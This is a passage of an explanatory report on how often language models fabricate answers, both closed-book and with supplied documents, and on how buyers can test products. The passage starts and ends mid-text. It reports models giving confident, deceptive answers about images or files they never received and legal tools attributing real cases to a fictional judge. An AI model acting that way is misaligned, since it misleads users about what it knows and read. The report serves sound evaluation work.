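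Hallucination rates vary widely between models. A post on arrowtsx.dev reports a rate of 94% for DeepSeek V4 Pro, which has 1.6 trillion parameters, and 28% for GLM-5.2, which has 753 billion. The post suggests that training on large amounts of factual text teaches a model to always have an answer, but it supports this with little more than those figures and one programming question. The two models also come from different developers and differ in much besides size.

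The rates for MiniCPM5-1B (1%), LFM3-1.7B (8%), GLM-5.2 (28%) and DeepSeek V4 Pro (94%) are weak evidence that guessing rises steadily with size, because these models attracted attention for their unusual rates and LFM3's comes from a different version of the test. Jackson and colleagues' finding deserves more weight because it covers all the open-weight models they tested.

### Other ways to count fabrication

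SimpleQA, which OpenAI released in 2024, is an earlier test of the same type. People wrote its questions by hand, whereas AA-Omniscience relies on a model to do so. Both distinguish wrong answers from abstentions, but SimpleQA's usual summary is an F-score, the harmonic mean of two percentages: right answers as a share of all questions, and right answers as a share of questions attempted. With c right answers, i wrong ones and N questions:

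$$F=\frac{2c}{N+c+i}$$

Some summary measures can hide a large difference in how much models guess. This table applies several measures to the SimpleQA results that Kalai and colleagues published for two OpenAI models, which were prompted with only the question.

| Measure | o4-mini | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers, share of all questions | 21% | 16% |
| Right answers, share of questions attempted | 21% | 43% |
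| F-score | 21% | 23% |
| Net score, as in AA-Omniscience | −56 | −5 |
| Hallucination rate, as in AA-Omniscience | 97% | 25% |

The models' F-scores differ by 2 points, while their hallucination rates differ by 72 points. A developer who looked only at the F-score would have little reason to prefer the model that made a quarter as many errors.

Google's FACTS benchmarks include a set of questions that models must answer from memory. Google DeepMind (2025) reported that the error rate on this set fell by 35% from Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3 Pro. Yet Gemini 3 Pro had a hallucination rate of 88% on AA-Omniscience, so it still usually guessed when it lacked an answer. A model can make fewer errors by learning more facts, even if it doesn't learn to abstain.

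HalluHard tests longer exchanges. A model answers a series of related questions and must cite sources for its factual claims, and an automated judge checks whether the sources support them. This can catch fabrication that short questions miss, such as citing a real document for something it doesn't contain. It also shows whether an early mistake leads to others. Results from such tests are harder to compare with hallucination rates, though, because longer replies contain more claims, and a model could lower its share of unsupported claims by adding easy ones.

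Other tests give every model questions without a right answer. In one medical version, researchers removed the correct option from 500 multiple-choice questions in the MedMCQA collection, so the only right response was to abstain. One of their measures was the *unsafe confident error rate*, which tracks wrong answers given with high confidence. Removing the correct option hardly changed the models' confidence, so these errors rose substantially. Some models persistently chose a wrong option with high confidence, while others were much better at abstaining.

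This measure comes closest to the ordinary meaning of confident fabrication, but it depends on where researchers set the threshold for high confidence and on how informative the model's stated confidence is. Removing the correct option also doesn't fully remove the effect of knowledge, because a model that knows the right treatment can notice that it is missing, while one that doesn't know may pick the most plausible alternative. A list of options also encourages a model to choose one, which an open question doesn't do.

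Reports of harm can't replace such tests. Voss cites a public tracker that had found 1,598 US court cases involving AI-fabricated citations by June 2026, up from roughly 200 a year earlier. The increase shows that fabrication remains a serious problem in practice, but the total could have grown even if each model fabricated less, because lawyers may have used AI far more often and courts may have become better at noticing invented cases.

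### Comparing models on the questions they both miss

Artificial Analysis could use the replies it already has to compare how often any two models gave wrong answers to the questions that neither got right. In the example of the model that filled in 35 gaps in its knowledge, the older and newer versions have 25 missed questions in common, and each gives wrong answers to 20 of them, so the apparent rise in guessing from 33% to 80% would disappear. If Fable 5.1 still guessed more often than Fable 5 on the questions both missed, the increase would reflect a real change in behaviour.

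Those questions would still include some on which one model had a false belief and the other had none. The ideal experiment would avoid this problem by giving several sizes of model, all trained in the same way, questions that none of them can answer. Researchers could ask about the outcome of a private meeting or the date of a court case that never took place. They would mix these with answerable questions so that a model couldn't do well by declining everything. They would also run the test both with and without the instruction to abstain, and publish all four grades for every question.

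The evidence so far suggests that such a test would find at most a weak trend with model size and much larger differences between developers. Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate fell by 38 points with no gain in accuracy, and on version 1.1, Gemini 4 Carbon's rate is more than 50 points below GPT-6.2 Astra's.

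## Whether supplying the document stops fabrication

Many business products give a model source documents in the hope that it will not have to guess. They either put whole documents in the prompt or use retrieval-augmented generation, which searches a collection and passes the most relevant passages to the model. Kadavath and colleagues found that a relevant article raises P(IK), the probability a model assigns to knowing the answer. Whether the model also stops making things up depends on what caused the fabrication.

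Suppose the lawyer uploads her supply contract and asks about the notice period. The model might misread the contract and answer ninety days instead of sixty. If the contract doesn't mention notice, the model might answer "sixty days" because that period is common in similar contracts. If the upload fails, it might describe the notice clause of a contract it never received. Better reading should reduce the first error but may do little about the other two, because avoiding them requires the model to detect that information is missing.

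Researchers use *grounding* to mean the ability to extract a fact that is in a document. The *fabrication rate* is how often a model gives a specific answer to questions that the supplied documents don't answer.

### Documents made from a database

The largest study to measure both is Roig (2026), *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* Roig works for Kamiwaza AI, which sells AI systems to businesses and so has a commercial interest in the subject. In Roig's method, RIKER, a program fills a database with invented people, companies and facts, then uses templates to turn the records into readable documents. It also writes questions from the database and marks each reply against the records. Such studies usually use real documents and need people or another model to judge the answers. RIKER uses no language model to write the documents or judge the replies, and no model can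 have memorized the invented facts.

Some questions need one document, such as what the monthly rent is in a particular lease. Others need several, such as how many leases a landlord has. The rest are trap questions, which the documents can't answer. One kind asks about a person or company that appears in none of the documents, so any specific answer must be invented. The other asks for a detail that a particular document leaves out, and a wrong answer might be invented or copied from a neighbouring document. Roig's fabrication rate combines the two kinds.

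Roig tested 35 open-weight models in more than 4,000 runs totaling 172 billion tokens. The documents filled 32,000 tokens (roughly 24,000 English words), 128,000 tokens or 200,000 tokens. The table uses each model's lowest fabrication rate at any setting.

| Length of documents | Models tested | Lowest fabrication rate | Models below 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 tokens | 35 | 1.19% (GLM 4.5) | 7 |
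| 128,000 tokens | 26 | 3.19% (GLM 4.5) | 5 |
| 200,000 tokens | 11 | 10.25% (Qwen3 Next 80B) | 0 |

The median model fabricated answers to about 25% of the traps at the shortest length. People who haven't tested every setting are likely to see somewhat higher rates. The bottom row looks worse than it is, because five of the seven models that stayed below 10% at 32,000 tokens, including GLM 4.5, were not among the 11 tested at 200,000 tokens.

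The rates for individual models may also depend on the particular trap questions used. In Roig's first RIKER study, *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems* (2026), Qwen3 Next 80B fabricated 40.9% of the time at 32,000 tokens. In the second study, two months later, its rate was 7.0%. The published percentages would fit a test with 11 traps in the first study and 126 in the second, each asked eight times. With 11 traps, a few questions can change a model's rate by tens of points. Even with 126, GLM 4.5's 1.19% would amount to 12 invented answers out of 1,008, perhaps all from two or three questions.

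### Good readers that still invent

Llama 3.1 70B extracted about 90% of the facts in the documents, but it fabricated answers to 53% of the trap questions at the setting that gave its best overall accuracy. The next table shows each model's result at its best setting for each measure, so Llama's fabrication rate is slightly lower there.

| Model, at 32,000 tokens | Grounding | Fabrication rate |
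|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.1 | 98% | 5% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 97% | 28% |
| GLM 4.5 Air | 91% | 3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 90% | 50% |

Suppose the lawyer asks 100 questions, and her documents contain the answers to 80 of them. GLM 4.5 Air and Llama 3.1 70B would each get about 73 of those 80 right. On the other 20, Llama would invent about ten answers and GLM fewer than one. If she tested the models only on questions her documents cover, they would seem equally good.

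Roig concludes that the two abilities are "distinct, weakly correlated properties". They do seem distinct, but the correlation doesn't seem weak. Across the 35 models, the correlation between grounding and fabrication, calculated from Roig's results, is about −0.7, so models with better grounding usually fabricated less. But the exceptions are large. Among the twelve models with grounding scores above 94%, fabrication rates ranged from 2% to 29%.

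### Size and training

Size predicts fabrication poorly within the Llama 3.1 family, where the 70-billion-parameter model did worst. The Qwen families show a clearer pattern.

| Family | Parameters | Lowest fabrication rate at 32,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 8, 70 and 405 billion | 40%, 50%, 27% |
| Qwen3 | 4, 8, 14 and 32 billion | 57%, 27%, 21%, 21% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 14, 32 and 72 billion | 26%, 21%, 21% |

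The largest Llama model fabricated a third less often than the smallest, a bigger difference than Roig suggests by calling their rates comparable. Increasing size seems to reduce fabrication mostly among small models, and then stops helping. None of these larger models came close to GLM 4.5 Air's 3% fabrication rate.

Changes in training affected the rate more. DeepSeek V3.1 has as many parameters as DeepSeek V3, but its rate was 6%, compared with 26% for V3. The rate for the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 fell from 57% to 25% in a later release, as we would expect if training determines how often models guess. Newer models aren't necessarily safer, though. The rate rose from 1% in GLM 4.5 to 7% in GLM 4.6 and 16% in GLM 4.7.

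### Longer documents

GLM 4.6 is the most alarming case in the study, with a fabrication rate that rose from 7% at 32,000 tokens to 14% at 128,000 and 70% at 200,000. It still extracted 58% of the facts in the document at the longest length, so a complete failure to process the text doesn't explain the fabrication. Qwen3 Next 80B also started at 7%, but its rate rose only to 8% and then 10% at the same lengths.

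Roig calls document length the strongest driver of increased fabrication. For the 11 models tested at all three lengths, the average of their lowest rates rose from 24% to 27% and then to 39%. But GLM 4.6 and GLM 4.7 account for two-thirds of the last increase. Without them, the average rises more steadily, from 26% to 30% and then to 35%. Seven of the 26 models tested at 128,000 tokens fabricated less there than at 32,000, although several of those seven were poor at everything. Longer documents therefore usually have a moderate effect, but they occasionally cause a sharp rise in fabrication that a test on short documents would not reveal.

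It is also unclear how much of the effect comes from length itself. Longer RIKER prompts contain more documents built from the same templates, so a model asked about a company that doesn't exist has more similar companies to confuse it with. One long contract might lead to less fabrication than a hundred leases with the same total number of words.

### Temperature

Businesses often try to limit fabrication by lowering the temperature, a setting that controls how often the software picks something other than the model's most likely next token. At zero, it always picks the most likely one. Roig compared zero with three higher settings in 90 combinations of model, length and hardware. Zero gave the lowest fabrication rate in 42 of them, and a higher setting did in the other 48. Roig takes this as evidence against always using zero.

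The comparison sets three higher temperatures against zero, so if temperature made no difference, one of the three would come out best about three-quarters of the time, or in roughly 68 cases. A temperature of zero therefore did better than chance would suggest, though the differences were usually small.

A stronger argument for higher temperatures is that at temperature zero, some models repeat themselves until they reach the length limit. Such replies are useless, though nobody will mistake them for answers. With 128,000 tokens of documents, this ruined 14% of Llama 3.1 8B's replies at temperature zero and 2% at the highest setting.

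### Passages that don't contain the answer

RIKER's traps concern invented companies, so a model can't answer them from memory. With real questions, a search may return passages on the right subject that don't settle the question, and the model may still be able to answer from memory. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) studies this situation. It defines a question as having *sufficient context* if the supplied text supports some plausible answer, even if that answer is false. Incomplete or contradictory text is insufficient, so the lawyer's contract, in which clauses 9 and 14 conflict, would not qualify.

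Joren and colleagues had Gemini 1.5 Pro judge whether each question came with sufficient context. Its judgments matched human labels on 93% of 115 difficult examples. They then tested four models, all now old, on three sets of questions. In one set, 55% of the questions had insufficient context, although its creators describe the set as answerable. The larger models (Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) did well when the context was sufficient, but often gave wrong answers instead of abstaining when it wasn't. Smaller models often made errors or abstained even when the context was sufficient.

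Supplying passages also made the models abstain less:

| Model | Abstained without passages | Abstained with passages |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84.1% | 52.0% |
| GPT-4o | 34.4% | 31.2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 100% | 18.6% |

Joren and colleagues suggest that any supplied text may make a model more confident, whether or not it helps. The table can't establish that, because it combines questions whose passages contained the answer with questions whose passages didn't, and models should abstain less often when the answer is there. The wrong answers to questions with insufficient context are better evidence.

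The models also answered correctly between 35% and 62% of the time when the context was insufficient. Some of these answers came from memory, some were lucky guesses at yes-or-no questions, and some combined a fact in the passage with one from memory. Joren and colleagues count them as correct. That is reasonable for trivia, but the lawyer wants to know what the contract says. If a model supplies the usual notice period from memory and the law implies the same period, the answer gives the right period but misdescribes the contract.

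Refusing to answer whenever the context was insufficient would also withhold the answers that models get right anyway. Joren and colleagues instead combined the sufficiency label with the model's own confidence to predict which answers were wrong, and withheld those with the highest predicted risk of error. This raised the share of given answers that were right by 2% to 10%. Training models on examples of "I don't know" worked less well. Those models often gave more right answers, but still made things up more often than they abstained.

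### Files that never arrive

A document can fail to reach the model without anyone noticing. *AI assistants often write confident analyses of documents they never received* (Hetzscholdt), an essay that Claude wrote, lists several causes: failed uploads, scans with no readable text, files cut off at a length limit and links that require a login. The user sees an attachment even though the model received only part of the text or none of it.

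OpenAI deleted all the images from CharXiv, a set of questions about charts from scientific papers, and tested its models on the questions. According to *Introducing GPT-5* (2025), the reasoning model o3 still gave confident answers about the missing images 86.7% of the time, compared with 9% for GPT-5.

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes the training behind the change. Developers gave GPT-5 tasks that were partly or wholly impossible and rewarded it for admitting that it couldn't complete them. They disabled its tools in some tasks and removed important content from the user's request in others. The card reports three relevant tests of GPT-5's reasoning version.

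| Test | o3 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Deceptive replies when the images were missing | 87% | 9% |
| Deceptive replies when the web-browsing tool was broken | 61% | 11% |
| Abstained when it should have (AbstentionBench) | 44% | 53% |

The two large improvements are on tests that closely resemble the training. The gain was only 9 points on AbstentionBench, which covers a much wider range of unanswerable questions. Training evidently can teach a model to notice a missing file, but these results give less reason to think the model will also notice a missing clause.

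The improvement was also fragile. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published four months later, reported that GPT-5.2 was more willing than earlier models to invent answers about missing images, partly because some prompts had strict format rules, such as "Only output an integer". A model that obeys such a rule can't say that the image is missing. Business software often imposes similar rules so that another program can read the reply, and a form with no place for "not found" can lead to the same mistake.

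### What the leaderboards measure

Roig tested no closed models, so the study has no figures for the GPT, Claude or Gemini families. Public leaderboards do cover them, but mainly measure grounding. Google's FACTS Grounding test gives a model a document and a request, and other models judge whether the response meets the request and stays within the document. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) reports these scores, along with scores for questions that models answered from memory:

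| Model | Grounded in a document | Answered from memory |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.2% | 63.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 69.0% | 76.4% |
| GPT-5 | 69.6% | 55.8% |
| Grok 4 | 54.7% | 58.6% |

Gemini 3 Pro had much more knowledge than its predecessor but scored about 5 points lower when working with documents. The margins of error, roughly 2 points on each score, can't easily explain that drop. More knowledge may even hurt performance with documents, since a model then has more to add that the document doesn't contain, but the scores alone can't show that this happened.

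By March 2026, GPT-5.2 led the FACTS Grounding leaderboard with 76.2%, according to a newsletter by Doroshenko. OpenAI had found the same model more likely to invent answers about missing images, so a high rank on a grounding leaderboard does not guarantee that a model will avoid fabrication when a file is missing.

Vectara, a company that sells software for answering questions from documents, runs another well-known leaderboard. Models summarize articles from a private collection and are scored on how often they add claims the article doesn't support. This test catches some fabrication, but summarizing never requires a model to say that an answer isn't in the document. Automated checking is also imperfect. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025), by researchers at Vectara, examines the limits of existing detectors and proposes showing the judging model errors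 that people have labelled in other summaries of the same article. With these examples, the model's judgements agreed with people's noticeably more often.

### Testing the current models

GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 Carbon are all newer than the models in these studies. On AA-Omniscience, which gives models no documents, Carbon guesses far less often than the other two. It might also guess less often when asked about the notice period in a contract that has no notice clause, or a page of plausible legal text might lead it to answer anyway.

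Researchers could test whether supplying the document stops fabrication by asking each model the same question with three versions of a generated document: one containing the fact, one with the fact deleted and one that is empty. Repeating the test with longer documents would show the length at which each model starts to fail. The added text should be similar records in some tests and unrelated text in others, to separate the effect of length from that of confusion between records. Half the prompts should require a fixed format that leaves no room for "not found".

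The test should also include each company's smaller models as well as its best one. If a company's small and large models invented missing clauses equally often, but rates differed widely between companies, training would be the more likely explanation. If the largest models almost never invented clauses, even at 200,000 tokens and under strict format rules, supplying the document would have solved most of the problem for anyone willing to pay for those models.

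## What buyers should test before relying on a model for questions about documents

Buyers need to know how often a particular product will invent answers about their own documents, and they can find that out without settling whether size or training causes fabrication. No published figure gives that rate, but the lawyer with the supply contract could estimate it with a few hundred questions. Most of the work is writing the questions and checking the replies.

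### Use public benchmarks only to make a shortlist

AA-LCR v1.1 is one of three Artificial Analysis benchmarks that come close to document work. It tests whether a model can combine facts from different places in long documents. Artificial Analysis (2025) contrasted the original version with "needle in the haystack" tests, which hide a single fact in a long text. Each of the 100 questions comes with about 100,000 tokens of company reports, legal texts or similar material, and another model compares the reply with a reference answer. Because a reply either matches the reference or doesn't, an abstention scores no better than an invented answer. Kimi K3 leads with 88.7%, according to Artificial Analysis' *AA-LCR v1.1*.

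GDP.pdf tests models on 100 tasks based on real professional documents, including manuals, wiring diagrams and blueprints (Epoch AI, *GDP.pdf*). A reply passes only if it meets every criterion for its task, about 13 on average. The best model in Artificial Analysis' *GDP.pdf Benchmark*, Gemini 4 Neon, passes 33.4% of the time. In one published example, Gemini 3.5 Flash met 10 of 11 criteria in a question about an inherited disorder but failed because it listed a related syndrome as a separate subtype. A model can therefore get much of the work right and still score low. In the launch results from Surge AI, which created the benchmark, GPT-5.5 met 77% of the criteria but passed 25% of the tasks. The grading model is not given the PDF, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, so it can miss an invented detail that no criterion covers.

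Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 checks for invented content. It is Artificial Analysis's version of a benchmark created by Harvey, which sells AI tools to law firms. Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra (2026) explain in *Introducing Harvey's Legal Agent Benchmark* that each task consists of an instruction, a client's documents and a piece of work to hand in for review. The Artificial Analysis version has 120 private tasks, each with 44 to 90 criteria. A separate check compares the finished work with the documents to find contradictions, content attributed to a document that doesn't contain it, and specific claims with no basis in the record. A single hallucination that would mislead a reader on a point of substance cuts the task's score to zero. The check doesn't cover citations to statutes or case law.

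These are selected results from Artificial Analysis' *Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 Benchmark*:

| Model and setting | Criteria met | Material hallucinations per task | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astra for Law 6.2 (Max) | 94.4% | 0.03 | 20.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (Max) | 93.8% | 0.06 | 15.0% |
| Qwen4 Max | 91.2% | 0.36 | 9.4% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 (Max) | 96.0% | 1.68 | 8.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (Medium) | 90.5% | 0.03 | 8.1% |
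| Claude Fable 5.2 (Max) | 91.0% | 0.75 | 7.2% |

Muse Spark 1.3 met the most criteria but also invented the most. A buyer who looked only at completeness would have put it first.

The results also show why a closed-book test can't replace one with documents. On the closed-book AA-Omniscience test, GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 have almost the same hallucination rate, which is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model doesn't get right. When both models were given the documents, Fable 5.2 produced about 12 times as many material hallucinations per task as GPT-6.2 Astra at the same setting.

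Some of that gap may come from the checker. Artificial Analysis uses GPT-6 Sol, an OpenAI model, to find hallucinations, and a single checker might miss the kinds of mistake it makes itself. Among the 15 leading entries, every OpenAI model has a rate below 0.1 and every other model has a rate of 0.36 or more. Artificial Analysis found little favouritism in the panel that applies the criteria, but that panel combines models from three developers.

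Small differences in the overall score mean little. GPT-6.2 Astra's scores of 15.0% at its highest setting and 13.3% at the next one listed differ by two of the 120 tasks. Scores from different versions of a benchmark aren't comparable either. Vals AI, another testing company, runs Harvey's benchmark with its own changes and warns against comparing its results with those of Artificial Analysis.

A sensible shortlist for questions about contracts would contain three or four products whose models read long documents well and have low hallucination counts. Buyers who work with medical records could also look at MLCR-AA, which requires models to name any gaps in the record that the conclusion depends on.

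### Test the whole product

Besides the model, a finished product includes software that converts files to text, searches them, selects passages and adds instructions to the prompt. If the search misses a contract's notice clause, even a model that rarely fabricates may wrongly report that the contract has none, and other models may make one up. A benchmark of the model alone would not reveal either error.

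The best-known evidence comes from legal research tools. Thomson Reuters and LexisNexis had promoted retrieval as nearly eliminating hallucination. In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) put 202 questions to three of the companies' tools and checked the replies by hand. They counted a reply as hallucinated if it contained a false statement or cited a source that didn't support its claim, and as incomplete if it refused to answer, didn't address the question or gave no source.

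Lexis+ AI answered 65% of the questions accurately and hallucinated on about 17%. Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research was accurate on 42% and hallucinated on about 33%. Ask Practical Law AI hallucinated about as often as Lexis+ AI, but more than 60% of its replies were incomplete. When incomplete replies are excluded, its hallucination rate was more than 40%, compared with about 20% for Lexis+ AI. A buyer who compared only the overall hallucination rates would have thought these two tools equally reliable.

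All three tools did better than GPT-4 working without a database, so retrieval probably helped. The study tested products launched in 2023 and early 2024, so its percentages are a poor guide to what the same companies sell now. The results do show that buyers can't rely on a vendor's assurance instead of testing a product.

Later tests are more favourable but measure something different. For Vals AI's *VLAIR*, lawyers and law librarians graded answers to about 200 questions on US law without knowing who had written them. The answers came from four AI products (Alexi, Counsel Stack, Midpage and ChatGPT) in July 2025, and from lawyers working without generative AI. The products scored between 74% and 78% overall, and the lawyers scored 69%. ChatGPT was as accurate as the specialist tools, at 80%, but scored lower for its sources.

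Those scores combine accuracy, sources and presentation, so they don't show how often a product made something up. When ChatGPT couldn't find a particular judgment or law, it usually said so and then answered from memory, which could earn partial credit. Such an answer may be useful in legal research but would be a fault in a review of the buyer's own contracts.

Vendors could also withdraw before publication, and Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025) reports that at least one major vendor did. The tools with published results may therefore perform better than the market as a whole. Vals AI also discloses that one or more of the participants are its customers.

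LawSites' *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025) describes an earlier Vals AI test that is closer to the buyer's problem because it covered questions about supplied documents. The test included products from Harvey, Thomson Reuters, vLex and Vecflow. Thomson Reuters' *Benchmarking and evaluating AI solutions in legal work* reports that the company's CoCounsel product scored between 73.2% and 89.6% on four tasks, beating the lawyers by more than 10 points on each. Even at 89.6%, a buyer would need to know whether the product lost the remaining points by leaving information out or by making it up.

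Buyers should therefore ask for a trial of the exact product on offer, with the same settings and upload route that staff will use. The test files should include their worst scans and longest contracts. RIKER showed that some models do well on short documents but fail badly on long ones. If the product fills in a form for another program to read, the test should use that form, which needs a place for "not found".

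It also helps to give some of the questions to the people who do the work now, because otherwise the buyer can't tell whether a 3% error rate would be an improvement.

### Write questions with and without answers

The question set needs six kinds of question. These examples use the lawyer's supply contracts.

| Kind | Example | Acceptable reply |
|---|---|---|
| Answerable | How much notice must the buyer give? (Clause 9 requires sixty days.) | Sixty days, with a reference to clause 9 |
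| Absent detail | What interest is due on late payments? (The contract has no such term.) | There is no such term in the contract |
| Non-existent entity | What insurance does the Harlow Freight contract require? (There is no such contract.) | No contract with that company is in the files |
| False premise | Why can the supplier raise prices every quarter? (It can do so once a year.) | A correction of the premise |
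| Conflicting documents | When does the contract expire? (The contract and the order form give different dates.) | Both dates, and a warning that they conflict |
| Missing or unreadable file | What does the attached price list charge for delivery? (The scan is blank.) | The file is missing or unreadable |

If a test has no answerable questions, a product could pass by declining everything. The simplest way to get comparable questions is to delete the clause that contains the answer from a copy of the contract and ask the same question about both versions. The lawyer must check that the same fact doesn't still appear in a schedule or a covering letter.

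Questions about things that don't exist can expose errors that look well sourced. Magesh and colleagues describe asking Lexis+ AI for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional. The tool cited a real case and attributed it to him. Anyone who checked only that the case existed would have missed the mistake.

False premises also occur by accident. Two questions in the Vals AI study named the wrong jurisdiction. Vals AI discovered one of these errors too late to rerun the question, but the lawyers and three of the four AI products had detected it. One question is weak evidence, but real users will make similar mistakes, and a product that answers without correcting them will mislead those users further.

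Two people should agree on the right answers before anyone sees the product's replies. Even professional test-makers make mistakes in their answer keys. Version 1.1 of AA-LCR corrected the answers to 16 of its 100 questions. The two people should also decide in advance how to grade a reply such as "The contract doesn't say, but sixty days is usual." The lawyer might accept that as an abstention because it separates the contract from general knowledge, but "Probably sixty days" would count as an invented answer with a hedge.

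Buyers should keep their test questions from the vendor, as Vals AI did, so that the vendor can't tune its product to them.

### Ask enough questions

Suppose a product invents answers to 9 of 300 questions that have no answer in the documents. The observed rate is 3%, but another 300 questions of the same kind might have given a higher or lower figure. The Wilson interval is a standard way to estimate the range of true rates that fit the result:

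$$\frac{\hat p+\dfrac{z^2}{2n}\;\pm\; z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

Here p̂ is the observed rate, n is the number of questions, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. For 9 out of 300, the interval runs from about 1.6% to 5.6%.

A perfect result also leaves some doubt. A product that invents an answer one time in 100 has about a 5% chance of answering 300 questions without inventing anything, because 0.99 to the power of 300 is about 0.05. After a perfect result, the highest plausible rate of invented answers is roughly 3 divided by the number of questions.

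| Questions without an answer | 95% interval if the product invents answers to 3% | Highest plausible rate if it invents none |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.0% to 8.5% | 3% |
| 300 | 1.6% to 5.6% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 2.1% to 4.3% | 0.3% |

A small test is still enough to reject a bad product. If a product invents answers to 25 of 100 such questions, its true rate is probably between 18% and 34%, which is high enough to reject it. Buyers need to write 200 more questions only for products that pass this first round.

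If the lawyer divides 300 questions equally among the five kinds without a straightforward answer, each kind gets 60. A tool that handles all 60 correctly could still fail on about 5% of similar questions. She should write more questions of whichever kind comes up most often in her work or would do the most damage if mishandled. The false-premise group in the study by Magesh and colleagues had only 22 questions, so even a tool that handled all of them correctly might have failed on 13% of similar questions.

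These calculations assume that the questions are independent. Ten questions about the same deleted clause provide less information than ten about different clauses, because a product that misses the deletion once will probably miss it again. The questions should come from many documents for this reason.

When two products answer the same questions, the lawyer can compare them question by question, which is more precise than comparing their separate intervals. Suppose one product invents answers to 9 of 300 questions and the other to 18. The intervals overlap (1.6% to 5.6% and 3.8% to 9.3%). But if both products failed on the same 6 questions, the first failed alone on 3 and the second failed alone on 12. If they were equally reliable, a split at least that uneven would occur only about 4% of the time.

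### Weight the results by the real mix of questions

A test set usually contains far more unanswerable questions than people ask in practice, so its overall error rate is misleading. The buyer should measure the two error rates separately and combine them in realistic proportions:

$$\text{share of responses that are wrong}=(1-u)\,e+u f$$

In this formula, u is the share of real questions with no answer in the documents, e is the rate of wrong answers to answerable questions, and f is the fabrication rate. If 10% of real questions have no answer and the product fabricates on 25% of those, then 2.5% of its responses are fabricated. If it also gets 2% of the answerable questions wrong, another 1.8% of its responses are wrong, for a total error rate of 4.3%.

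A test with equal numbers of answerable and unanswerable questions would have put fabrications at 12.5% of responses, five times the actual rate for this buyer. That figure could be too low for another buyer, such as a company that runs the same checklist of 50 questions on every contract it acquires. If a typical contract doesn't answer 60% of those questions, the same product would fabricate 15% of its responses.

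To estimate u, the lawyer could take 200 questions that colleagues asked by email or in an existing search system, and have someone check how many have answers in the documents. She should repeat this after a few months of use, since people ask different questions once they have a tool that always replies.

### Score errors by what they cost

If a buyer only counts right answers, an invented notice period scores the same as "I can't find one." The buyer can correct this by subtracting from the score, for each error, the number of right answers it would take to make up for it, for example nine.

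| Product | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Score if an error costs 1 | Score if an error costs 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 10 | 0 | 80 | 0 |
| B | 75 | 2 | 23 | 73 | 57 |

Product A scores higher on accuracy, and it remains the better choice as long as the penalty for an error is less than about 1.9 times the credit for a right answer. When the penalty is nine times the credit, A's 10 errors cancel out its 90 right answers, while B still scores 57. Under the scoring rule that Kalai and colleagues proposed, a penalty of nine corresponds to answering only when more than 90% sure.

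Abstentions also take time, because someone has to look up the answer. If each one subtracted as many points as a right answer adds, B, the cautious product, would score 34, still well above A. B would lose its lead only if each abstention subtracted about two and a half times that many points.

How much harm an error does depends on how the answer is used. If a lawyer reads every cited clause before advising a client, an invented clause wastes a few minutes. If the model's answers go straight into a table of termination dates for 400 contracts, nobody may notice an error until the company misses a termination date. The buyer may need to weigh errors differently for each use, and perhaps choose a different product.

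### Find out whether hedges and scores predict errors

A product that makes some mistakes can still be useful if it marks the doubtful answers. A buyer can test whether it does by setting aside the questions it declined to answer, sorting the remaining answers by whether they contain a hedge, and comparing the error rates of the two groups.

| | Answers | Wrong | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedged | 50 | 20 | 40% |
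| Not hedged | 350 | 14 | 4% |

In this case, the hedges are informative. Staff who checked only the 50 hedged answers would read an eighth of the total and catch 20 of the 34 errors, compared with about four if the hedges were scattered at random. The 14 errors without a hedge matter too, because people will probably believe them.

Some products attach a percentage or a label such as "high confidence" to each answer. The buyer should ask what it measures, since it may reflect how closely the search matched the question rather than how likely the answer is to be right. The buyer can then use AUROC, which measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, to test whether the score helps in deciding which answers to check.

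A confidence score of 0.9 doesn't necessarily mean a 90% chance that the answer is right. Even a score that ranks answers well may be far too high, and changing the prompt can change what the score means, as Kim and Kang showed for token probabilities.

The buyer can find a cut-off by experiment, using half the questions to choose a score below which staff will check every answer, then counting the errors above that score in the other half. Using the same questions for both steps would make the cut-off look better than it is.

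### Check that citations support the claims

A link to a real document makes an answer look reliable whether or not the document supports it. Magesh and colleagues call an answer *misgrounded* if it is correct but misstates what its source says or cites a source that doesn't apply. They argue that such errors may be more dangerous than citing an invented case, because finding them requires someone to read and understand the source.

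A reviewer should open a random sample of perhaps 200 citations and check whether each cited passage exists, supports the claim, and is the right passage to rely on. The last check catches superseded drafts. Lexis+ AI made a comparable mistake when it described an abortion-law standard that the Supreme Court had overruled and cited a real, valid case in support.

The reviewer should also count the factual claims that have no citation. Otherwise a product could improve its score by citing only claims that are easy to support.

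### Check the automatic grader against people

Grading 600 replies by hand takes days, so buyers will want another model to do it. This can work, but overall agreement with human graders is a poor test of the model doing the grading. If a product fabricates in 3% of its replies, a grader that never flags anything will agree with human graders on 97% of them.

The two kinds of grading error need separate measurement. Suppose a grader catches 80% of fabrications and wrongly flags 2% of sound replies. When the true rate is 3%, it will report

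$$0.03\times0.80+0.97\times0.02\approx 0.043$$

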